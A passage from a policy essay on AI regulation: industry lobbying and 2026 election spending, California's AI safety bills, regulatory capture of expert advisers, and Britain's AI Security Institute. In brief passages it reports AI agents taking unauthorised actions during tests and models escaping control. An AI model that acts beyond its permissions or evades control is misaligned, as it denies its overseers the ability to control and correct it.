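Lobbying costs AI firms little compared with what a rule could cost them. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed roughly $3 million of federal lobbying for 2025. Anthropic earns about $90 million a day in 2026, so it makes that much in under an hour. AI firms that sell to the military are also spending more on lobbying. Dozens of them spent over $10 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to an OpenSecrets count in Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*, though much of that lobbying probably concerned contracts rather than safety rules.

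The larger sums went into the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated. One, Leading the Future, was founded in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national framework that would override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

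Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, also gets most of its known money from the industry. Anthropic gave about $40 million to organisations linked to the network, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company required that its gifts to the network's non-profit arm not be used for election campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money.

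NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the fullest tally of both sides. It puts Public First's spending at more than $63 million, by the network's own count, and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. Other totals are much lower. White's tracker shows $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, and ynet, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives $72.3 million for the two sides together.

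| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Total spending (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending by all groups on the same side (ynet) | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress (NDTV Profit) | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
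| Spending on Alex Bores's primary (Stan) | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The totals differ partly because they count different things. The lead committee of Leading the Future had paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Adding those transfers to the other committees' advertising spending counts the same money twice. Some spending also went to state races, which a count of congressional seats leaves out.

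On either count, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more. Olson's argument gives no reason to expect this from ordinary people with £7 each at stake, but that side consisted largely of a developer and people who had grown rich from AI. The election therefore looked more like Wilson's interest-group politics, with concentrated money on both sides. A safety adviser whose recommendation Anthropic disliked could not count on the same help.

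### What election spending can and cannot prove

The spending shows that investors and executives thought AI rules were worth fighting over and could organise quickly, but it doesn't show that their money changed any law. Even the simpler claim that it changed who won elections is hard to support.

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, but many of them would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the problem with such figures using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put much of its general-election money into safe seats. Less than a week before the vote, Sledge found that just 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

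Candidates backed by large donors often lost races whose outcome was in doubt. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost a seat that her party had held for more than two decades. Elon Musk gave $486 million, but only two of the 40 candidates he had backed with at least $100,000 won, according to The Straits Times' *Musk gave record $629 million to super PACs in US midterm elections* (2026). These losses don't prove that AI money repels voters, because many Republicans would have lost that year without it. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to anger about living costs and the war in Iran.

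The contest that bore most directly on safety rules was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost, even though his supporters had outspent his opponents. But Leading the Future didn't gain an obvious ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and promised the AI companies in his victory speech that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

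It may have wanted to frighten other legislators instead. A state senator who sees $8 million spent against Bores may quietly drop an audit requirement from her own bill, and nobody could see that in election results. The evidence is mixed. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with help from Public First. The attack on Bores also angered OpenAI's staff so much that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told the outlet that members of Congress would fear voters more than AI money, though he works for a progressive advocacy group and has reason to hope so.

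The advertisements were also a poor guide for legislators to what voters think of AI rules, because many never mentioned AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins because of such an advertisement has no mandate on AI, but may still feel grateful to whoever paid for it.

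Politicians' gratitude to donors could matter after the election. In 2016 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an experiment in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. When the group revealed that those attending were donors, senior officials were available three to four times as often. The experiment measured access and could not show whether the meetings changed votes. But access is most useful to people who want to stop something, because a federal law has to pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. An industry that wants to block or weaken a rule therefore needs far fewer allies than an adviser who wants to create one.

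The industry can still lose badly. In 2025 its allies proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI rules, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it out. Under the four-step argument, the vote should have been closer. But the ban would also have taken powers away from 50 state governments, which are themselves an organised interest, so the vote is an imperfect test of how firms fare against the public.

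### California's vetoed bill

California offers a better test because the same legislator, Scott Wiener, wrote a strict bill and then a mild one, and the governor commissioned expert advice in between. The first bill, SB 1047, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a catastrophe.

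Wiener had weakened the bill before the final vote. In August 2024 he dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for lying to it, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that developers could not escape the law by leaving, since it applied to any developer that did business in the state.

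Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a fact Lindblom would expect a governor to have in mind. His stated objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said that rules should be based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do, and on the same day he announced that outside experts would help the state develop them.

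### What the experts recommended

Three people led the working group: Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment (a research institute), and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 the month before the veto. With her as one of its leaders, the governor could be fairly confident that the group would not recommend reviving the strict bill he had just vetoed, though her presence doesn't make the group's advice wrong.

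The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. It took no position on particular bills. It recommended that developers disclose how they test and secure their models, that governments set up a system for reporting incidents, and that the law protect employees who reveal dangers. It also favoured checks by outside evaluators, with legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. It did not call for a ban on releasing dangerous models. In the final report, the group said that evidence of some serious risks, including help for novices trying to make weapons, had grown since the draft.

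Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

| Duty on developers | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Working group, 2025 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Required | Not recommended | **Dropped** |
| Be able to shut a model down fully | Required | Not recommended | **Dropped** |
| Pay for an outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Favoured outside evaluation | **Dropped**; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
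| Write and publish a safety plan | Required, with redactions | Recommended disclosure of safety practices | **Kept** for large developers |
| Report dangerous incidents | Within 72 hours | Recommended a reporting system | **Kept**, but within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | Required | Recommended | **Kept**, mainly for staff who work on these risks |
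| Publish a report when releasing a new model | Not required | Recommended disclosure of testing | **Added** |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | No specific duty recommended | **Added** for large developers |
| Highest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | None proposed | **Cut** to $1 million per violation |

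The pattern fits the prediction that the rules would be diluted. The duties that disappeared were the ones that could have delayed or stopped a product's release. Nearly all the remaining duties require developers to document something and report it. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million for a model with $100 million in computing costs, and from $100 million to $1 million for a model with $1 billion in computing costs.

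SB 53 also uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, and its revenue test exempts still more developers from the main duties. If his chief worry in 2024 was that small models escaped the rules, the bill he signed in 2025 did nothing about it. The difference was that SB 53 cost firms less. A defender of the governor could answer that a law that only collects information needs less evidence behind it than one that can keep a product off the market, and that SB 53 will produce the evidence he said was missing. That is a reasonable position, but it concerns how much proof to demand before imposing costs on firms, and more of the veto message was about model size.

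### Did the experts change the result?

Newsom rejected the release ban, the shutdown duty and the large fines before the expert group met, so the experts cannot have caused those measures to be dropped. They could only have influenced what California adopted afterwards.

There is a fairly good case that the experts made SB 53 stricter. When Wiener introduced the bill in early 2025, it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the experts' final report, he added requirements for safety plans, transparency reports and incident reporting, and presented the changes as a response to the report. Without it, California might have passed only the narrow version that year.

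Wiener, however, may have used the panel's advice to justify rules he already wanted. Safety plans and incident reports had been in SB 1047, so he had little need for a panel of professors to suggest them. The panel protected him against a second veto, since Newsom could not easily refuse a bill that followed his own experts' advice. Boswell would call this a substantiating use of expertise. The panel still had influence if California would otherwise have passed a narrower law.

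The experts seem less important in light of New York's law. The state's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and fines of up to $30 million. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. So a second governor removed the same kind of duty, although California's working group had not advised her. The comparison is imperfect because New York deliberately brought its text close to SB 53. But it suggests that once California had written SB 53, resistance to costly duties was enough to produce a similar law.

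The experts had favoured outside audits, which would have cost firms money. The July version of SB 53 required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but the legislature removed that duty in September, shortly before passing the bill. It also left out the legal protection for outside researchers. California followed most of the group's recommendations, but the share was probably much lower when weighted by cost, since an annual audit would have been the most expensive of them.

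California returned to outside checks on AI in 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed SB 813 to let approved private bodies certify AI models, with some protection from lawsuits for developers who volunteered. AB 1405, as introduced, required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, required developers to hire an auditor. That design makes audits more trustworthy for firms that want them and costs nothing to firms that don't, so it avoids the opposition that got the audit requirement removed from SB 53. But OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law even though it requires yearly audits. By then the industry was evidently willing to accept the cost of audits, and California's legislators may have given up the audit requirement in 2025 more readily than they needed to.

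## Advisers who depend on firms for access, information and staff

California's experts published their advice before the legislature dropped the most expensive parts, so anyone can compare what they recommended with what the legislature kept. Costs to firms can also weaken advice earlier, while the adviser is still assessing how dangerous a model is. An adviser who needs a firm's models, data or former employees may judge the danger to be smaller than an independent adviser would, and the minister then follows the milder advice.

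This is a form of capture, which means steering a public body toward the interests of the firms it oversees and away from the public's. Firms can capture an adviser without offering the votes and money that Stigler described.

### How firms can capture an adviser

In "Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture" (2010), the American legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how firms can use information to capture regulators. American agencies must consider every relevant comment on a proposed rule or risk losing in court, and firms can submit as much material as they like. A firm can therefore overwhelm officials with technical detail that only other specialists have time to dispute. Wagner, Barnes and Peters examined 90 air-pollution rules in "Rulemaking in the Shade" (2011) and found that industry had far more contact with officials than public-interest groups did, much of it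 before the agency had published a proposal. Advisers on frontier AI more often have too little information, because developers hold most of the evidence and can decline to share it.

Advisers may also defer to a firm because they share its outlook or admire its staff. In "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis" (2014), James Kwak tried to explain why American regulators had gone so easy on banks before 2008, when few of them had anything obvious to gain. He argued that officials more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, look up to or know. A young tester who studied with a developer's engineers and considers them the cleverest people in the field may trust their assurances more than the evidence warrants. This kind of capture is very hard to prove, because an official persuaded by a good argument behaves just like one swayed by admiration for the person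 making it.

Hoping to work for a firm later can bias an adviser. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in "From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?", found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But an official can also impress future employers by being tough and competent. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively.

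Two British cases have raised concerns about people who shape AI policy going on to work for AI firms. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee in Parliament, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI as Prime Minister, also went on to advise Anthropic. Officials who reviewed the appointment found no suggestion that he had made any decision in expectation of the job, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* mentions only one meeting with the company, at a roundtable. Neither case is evidence that anyone bent their advice, but current advisers can see where their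 predecessors went. They can also see that ties to a firm carry a risk, because one American official has already lost a job over them.

Complexity is a separate problem. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argued in "Complexity, Capacity, and Capture" (2014) that hardly anyone outside some industries understands them well enough to predict what a rule would do. The government then has to believe the firms, hire their staff or leave the industry alone. Disclosure doesn't solve this, because even if a developer handed over every file on a model, officials without the right training wouldn't understand them.

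Britain has done much more to address complexity than secrecy. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, according to Mint. Some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and may have brought their former employers' outlook along with their skills. Yet Mint's columnist reports that many staff privately want more government intervention, which is not what Kwak's theory would predict. They work under strict non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders rely almost entirely on second-hand accounts.

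### What a firm will tell an adviser

An adviser can still learn something from a firm that wants weaker precautions. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982) shows how much, using a model in which one party knows the facts and can say anything, and the other has to act on what it hears.

Suppose the risk from a new AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows this number. The adviser chooses a response on the same scale, from 0 (release the model at once) to 1 (don't release it), and wants the response to equal the risk. The developer wants the response to be 0.1 lower than the risk. Each side is worse off the further the response is from the one it wants.

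The developer can't credibly report an exact risk. If the adviser believed the number, a developer with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4 to get the response it wanted. The adviser would expect this and add 0.1 to every report, the developer would then understate the risk by more, and soon the reports would be uninformative. Vaguer messages are more credible, because a developer that lies in one may get a response much lower or higher than it wants.

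In this example, the most informative outcome has two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". The adviser learns only which range the risk is in, so its best response is the midpoint of that range, 0.35 after the first message and 0.85 after the second. The developer picks the message whose response is closer to the one it wants.

| True risk | Response the developer wants | Distance from 0.35 | Distance from 0.85 | Message it sends |
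|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | "Below 0.7" |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | "Below 0.7" |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | "Above 0.7" |

At a risk of exactly 0.7, the developer wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from the two possible responses, 0.35 and 0.85, so it has no preference between them. At any other risk, it does better by truthfully reporting whether the risk is above or below 0.7. A line at 0.5 would fail because the responses would then be 0.25 and 0.75. A developer with a risk of 0.55 would want 0.45, so it would do better by falsely claiming to be below the line.

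A third message would also fail. The developer is indifferent at every dividing line only if each range is 0.4 shorter than the one below it, and the ranges must add up to 1. Two ranges of 0.7 and 0.3 meet both conditions. Three ranges would have to measure about 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, which is impossible because a length can't be negative.

Without a message, the adviser would choose 0.5 and miss the right response by 0.25 on average. The two messages cut the average miss to 0.145, but they still allow bad mistakes, because a model with a risk of 0.69 gets the same response as one with a risk of 0.01. If the developer wanted a response at least 0.25 lower than the right one, the adviser could not believe anything it said. The developer is likely to want a larger reduction when a strict response would cost it more, so advisers learn least from firms when the most money is at stake.

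Compulsory access to models would let the adviser measure the risk directly. With a perfect test, the response would always equal the risk, and the developer's messages would no longer matter. Even a test that was always off by 0.1 would improve on the average error of 0.145.

The developer would gain too. Under the two messages, the response is 0.165 away from the one it wants on average, compared with exactly 0.1 when the adviser knows the truth. So before it knows what the tests will find, a developer can sincerely promise to submit its models. If a model then turns out to have a risk of, say, 0.45, the developer will be tempted to break the promise, because it wants a response of 0.35 and the adviser would choose that after hearing "below 0.7". A legal duty to submit models would hold the developer to its promise.

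The example simplifies in two ways. Real developers are often unsure how dangerous their own models are, which gives them another reason to want tests, and real advisers can only recommend a response. But an adviser without independent access still has to guess how much a firm is leaving out.

### Early evidence on AI policy

Researchers have only begun to look for capture in AI policy. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the United States for "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?". The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They named these channels most often:

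- agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss (15 of 17 interviews)
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13)
- influence over academics (10)
- managing the information that policymakers receive (9)
- cultural capture through status (7)
- influence over the media (7)

These counts show which channels experts noticed, not how much each one changed policy. With only seventeen interviews, the difference between 9 and 7 means little. Information and status may rank below lobbying because they matter less or because they are harder to see.

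Later work has mostly counted who takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half of the 143 members of the European committee drafting technical standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies. That gave industry an opportunity to capture the committee, but some of those members may have argued for strict standards. A better test would be to give the same model to two teams, one that relied on the developer's goodwill and one that didn't, and compare their conclusions. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

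### Britain's voluntary tests

AISI is a useful case because it has plenty of money and skill but depends on developers for access. Britain launched it as the AI Safety Institute at a summit in November 2023, with about two dozen researchers. At the summit, nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed to let governments test their models before release, but they were slow to do so. MLex reported that a model Anthropic submitted in 2024 was thought to be only the second the institute had received.

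Access improved after that, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Ministers presented the arrangement as a partnership. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said in February 2025 that the government could run its tests because it worked with the companies at the frontier. On the same day, the government renamed the institute and announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. But his department now wanted Anthropic's help with growth as well as access to its models for testing, so it had two reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

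AISI has varied in how much it tells the public about particular firms. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, it has run 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, and all of them proved vulnerable. But it kept the models anonymous, so a hospital choosing between two of them couldn't tell which had held up better. In January 2026 an MP asked which of four named developers had given AISI early access to their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested".

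It is unclear whether the firms asked for this discretion. AISI has been willing to embarrass them. In August 2026 it reported that its testers had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, and TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* calls AISI one of the most direct critics of how such agents behave. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI soon afterwards, but there is no evidence that it was retaliating. According to ITPro, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

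Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his parliamentary committee had waited almost two months for AISI to reply to its request for a meeting, and that AISI then proposed a date when members would be away. This may only be poor administration, but MPs are among the few outsiders who could check whether AISI has grown too close to the firms.

### The law that ministers promised

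Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year. According to Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (2025), one of the bill's main aims was to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. This would have ended AISI's dependence on the companies' goodwill, at least formally.

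No such bill reached Parliament. In February 2025 unnamed Labour sources told *The Guardian* that ministers were delaying it to please the Trump administration, and a month later Onwurah worried publicly that they might abandon it. In May 2026 an MP asked for enforceable standards. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the minister's answer that regulations already applied to AI where people use it. The answer left out developers' duties before release. By September, after Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister, there was still no government bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but bills without government support rarely become law.

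It isn't clear how far costs to firms explain the delay. The LabourList contributor, who supports regulation, blamed competing priorities. Jackson mentions concern that stricter rules would deter companies such as Google and Meta from expanding in Britain, which is the fear Lindblom described. She also cites a Microsoft report that put the cost of a five-year delay in adopting AI at more than £150 billion. But a testing duty would delay new models by weeks, so that figure is a poor guide to the bill's effects. Accounts from inside the government attribute the delay more to Washington than to any firm.

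AISI isn't known to have publicly recommended the law, so we can't say that ministers overruled it. If its staff privately wanted intervention, as Mint's columnist reports, the institute may have softened its advice, or it may have told ministers more than it published.

Britain may have held back from supporting mandatory testing of AI models partly because it feared losing the access that firms already gave it voluntarily. In September 2026 more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, backed a Finnish proposal to require testing of frontier models before release, but Britain had not signed. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, suggested a reason in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. He said Britain has special access to American models through AISI, and that this is partly why the government will want to stay "in lock step with the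 United States". Jones was in a good position to know, though he was also urging the government to sign.

### How Britain lost access and got it back

Staying close to Washington protected that access only briefly. According to ITPro, the American request to withhold models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and affected Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. A senior American official said the firms were American and the policy applied to every new frontier model.

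Two and a half weeks later, the US government reversed its position. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a report that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. Narayan himself credited a summit at which King Charles had brought ministers and technology executives together. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes the new position as permission for American developers to share their models. British diplomacy had worked, but the UK gained no right to the next model because developers could still choose not to share it.

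The episode is weak evidence of capture, because no developer is known to have withheld a model for fear of what AISI would find, but it shows that AISI depends on the White House as well as on the firms. TNW reported that Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He wrote that before the reversal, but the October arrangement does not rule out another block.

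### New money and a warning

The autumn Budget gave AISI an additional £120 million, nearly two years' spending at its existing rate. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had asked for more AISI funding and welcomed it as a win, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Its support is unsurprising, since firms get testing that taxpayers pay for. The money will pay for more skilled testers, which helps with McCarty's problem of complexity, but it doesn't give AISI a right to see firms' models.

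The same Budget created a new dependence on the firms. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, but at face value the two firms could contribute twice as much as the government. The laboratory won't judge their models, so it doesn't face the same conflict as AISI. But the credits would give ministers another reason to avoid a quarrel with either company.

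On 29 November AISI gave the government its bluntest public warning so far. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI had measurements to support the warning. The length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports. AISI would probably not have written such a letter if it had become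 too comfortable with the firms.

Burnham asked AISI to publish it and read its main conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his response. He would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI would publish proposals for international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered to have AISI evaluate their models, but he announced no duty on them to accept.

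### What AISI has changed

AISI's letter probably had some effect on what the government did. AI had seemed a side issue for Burnham when he took office in July, and The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who thought it had taken the letter and a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get him "truly exercised" about it. The letter and the attack came within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Burnham had also phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. He may have been looking for support for a speech he already meant to give, although AISI had also been briefing him.

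| Development | What changed | Cost to frontier developers that they did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing since 2023 | AISI found flaws that developers could fix before release | None |
| The promised safety law | Nothing | None |
| Return of access, October 2026 | AISI could test American models again | None |
| Extra £120 million | More testing and research | None; taxpayers pay |
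| Incident-reporting plans, October 2026 | Ministers are considering amendments to a cyber security bill | None yet |
| Response to the letter, November 2026 | A cabinet committee and a place on the G20 agenda | None yet |

Most of these changes gave AISI more prominence or capacity. Testing has also made some models safer, but only because developers were persuaded to make changes. None of the changes in the table has yet cost a developer money against its will.

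Incident reporting could become the exception. Narayan said in an October speech that the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The amendments might make developers report when their models escape control, as several did in 2026. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the duty might apply only to the victims, such as hospitals and power companies. In the same speech, Narayan told developers not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks, but the law doesn't require them to comply.

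### Would compulsion produce worse information?

The best argument for the voluntary system is that a willing firm gives testers more than any law could force it to give. Its engineers can explain a model's odd behaviour, share an unfinished version or switch off the filters so that testers can see how the model behaves without them. A firm under compulsion might hand over only what the law lists, after its lawyers had checked it. Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that only Britain and the United States had access to frontier models before release, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The EU has much stricter AI laws, yet its cyber security agency needed months of talks to get access to Mythos 5 and still had no access to version 5.1 in early September.

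The comparison with the EU offers only weak support for the voluntary system. The EU agency does not enforce the AI Act, so its difficulties are little evidence of what legal compulsion can achieve. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 either. A legal minimum also need not stop firms from cooperating beyond it. Bank supervisors can legally demand documents, and bankers still talk to them informally, partly because they know the supervisors could use that power.

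A duty would also make a firm's silence easier to interpret. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in "Good News and Bad News" (1981) that voluntary disclosure can work very well if the audience assumes the worst about anything a seller leaves out. Firms with fairly safe models would then submit them to avoid suspicion, and only those with the worst models would hold back. But this works only if everyone knows the firm could have disclosed and if staying silent hurts it. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, it might have been avoiding scrutiny or keeping in step with Washington, and AISI had no way to penalise it either way. A legal duty would have required the firm to hand over the model or break the law.

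British law alone might not have been enough in September. If the US government forbids American firms to share a model and the British government requires it, the firms have to disobey one of them or keep the model out of Britain. They would probably leave the smaller market, and British businesses and hospitals would lose the model too. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. That condition would put more pressure on firms if the countries behind the Finnish proposal imposed it together, because a developer can give up British customers far more easily than customers in more than 20 countries.

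## Why governments keep, sideline or dismiss experts

An adviser may have every model and file she needs and tell the minister that a release would be too dangerous. The minister then has to decide what to do about both the advice and the adviser. Four outcomes are possible for the adviser.

| Fate | What happens to the adviser | What happens to her advice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept and heard | Stays in post and sees ministers | The government considers it and sometimes acts on it | After AISI's letter of November 2026, the Prime Minister announced a cabinet committee on AI |
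| Kept and overruled | Stays in post and sees ministers | The government hears it and decides otherwise | British ministers tightened the law on cannabis against their drug advisers' recommendation |
| Sidelined | Stays in post but loses meetings, publications or money | The government stops asking for it | The FDA held 50 meetings of its drug panels in 2012 and 18 in 2021 |
| Dismissed | Loses the post | It stops, or she gives it from outside | Britain removed its chief drugs adviser in 2009 |

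Ministers overrule advisers as a normal part of working with them. An adviser who loses one argument can still win the next, because ministers keep consulting her. If they sideline her, she loses that chance, and this is hard for outsiders to notice because the government has no refusal to record.

### Why a government may prefer sidelining

A dismissal is easy to report because it happens to one person on one day. The expert is then free to give interviews, and her colleagues may resign in sympathy. Ministers have to explain why they dismissed someone they recently praised.

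Officials sideline an adviser through small acts that each have an innocent explanation, such as cancelling a meeting, holding a report back for further review, or taking months to fill a vacancy. The adviser often can't complain in public without breaking the rules of her job. Meanwhile, employing experts still makes the government look competent, the use of expertise that Boswell calls legitimizing. The government can also easily change its mind, since the minister only has to call the adviser if an accident makes her useful again.

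Sidelining works badly on an adviser who has her own audience, such as a professor who can keep lecturing whether or not ministers invite her to meetings. It also works badly when the law requires ministers to consult the adviser before they act.

### Which experts leaders trust

Leaders give the most freedom to experts who roughly share their goals, a pattern political scientists call the ally principle. Suppose a minister believes the right wait before an AI model's release is 0, 20 or 40 days, depending on the model, with each equally likely. If he orders 20 days every time, he misses the right wait by about 13 days on average. An expert who can tell the three kinds of model apart, but always adds 5 days for extra safety, would miss by only 5. If she always added 30 days instead, she would miss by 30, and the minister would do better ordering 20 days every time, however good her tests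 were.

He can't solve this by subtracting 30 days from her recommendation, because she would soon learn to add more, like the developer in Crawford and Sobel's model who slants every report. An expert can therefore lose the government's trust after an election without changing her views, because the new minister wants a different balance between safety and speed.

The ally principle assumes that experts exist. In "Slackers and Zealots" (2007), Sean Gailmard and John Patty asked why anyone would become one. In their model, officials can acquire expertise that is useful only in their government job, and the legislature decides how much discretion over policy to give them. Officials who don't care about policy, the "slackers", never acquire expertise, while the "zealots", who care a great deal, acquire it only if they expect enough discretion to use it. A government that wants experts must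 therefore employ people with strong views and let them act on those views some of the time. Gailmard and Patty conclude that officials' incentives work against the old ideal of a civil servant who is both expert and neutral.

### Why ignoring advice empties the post later

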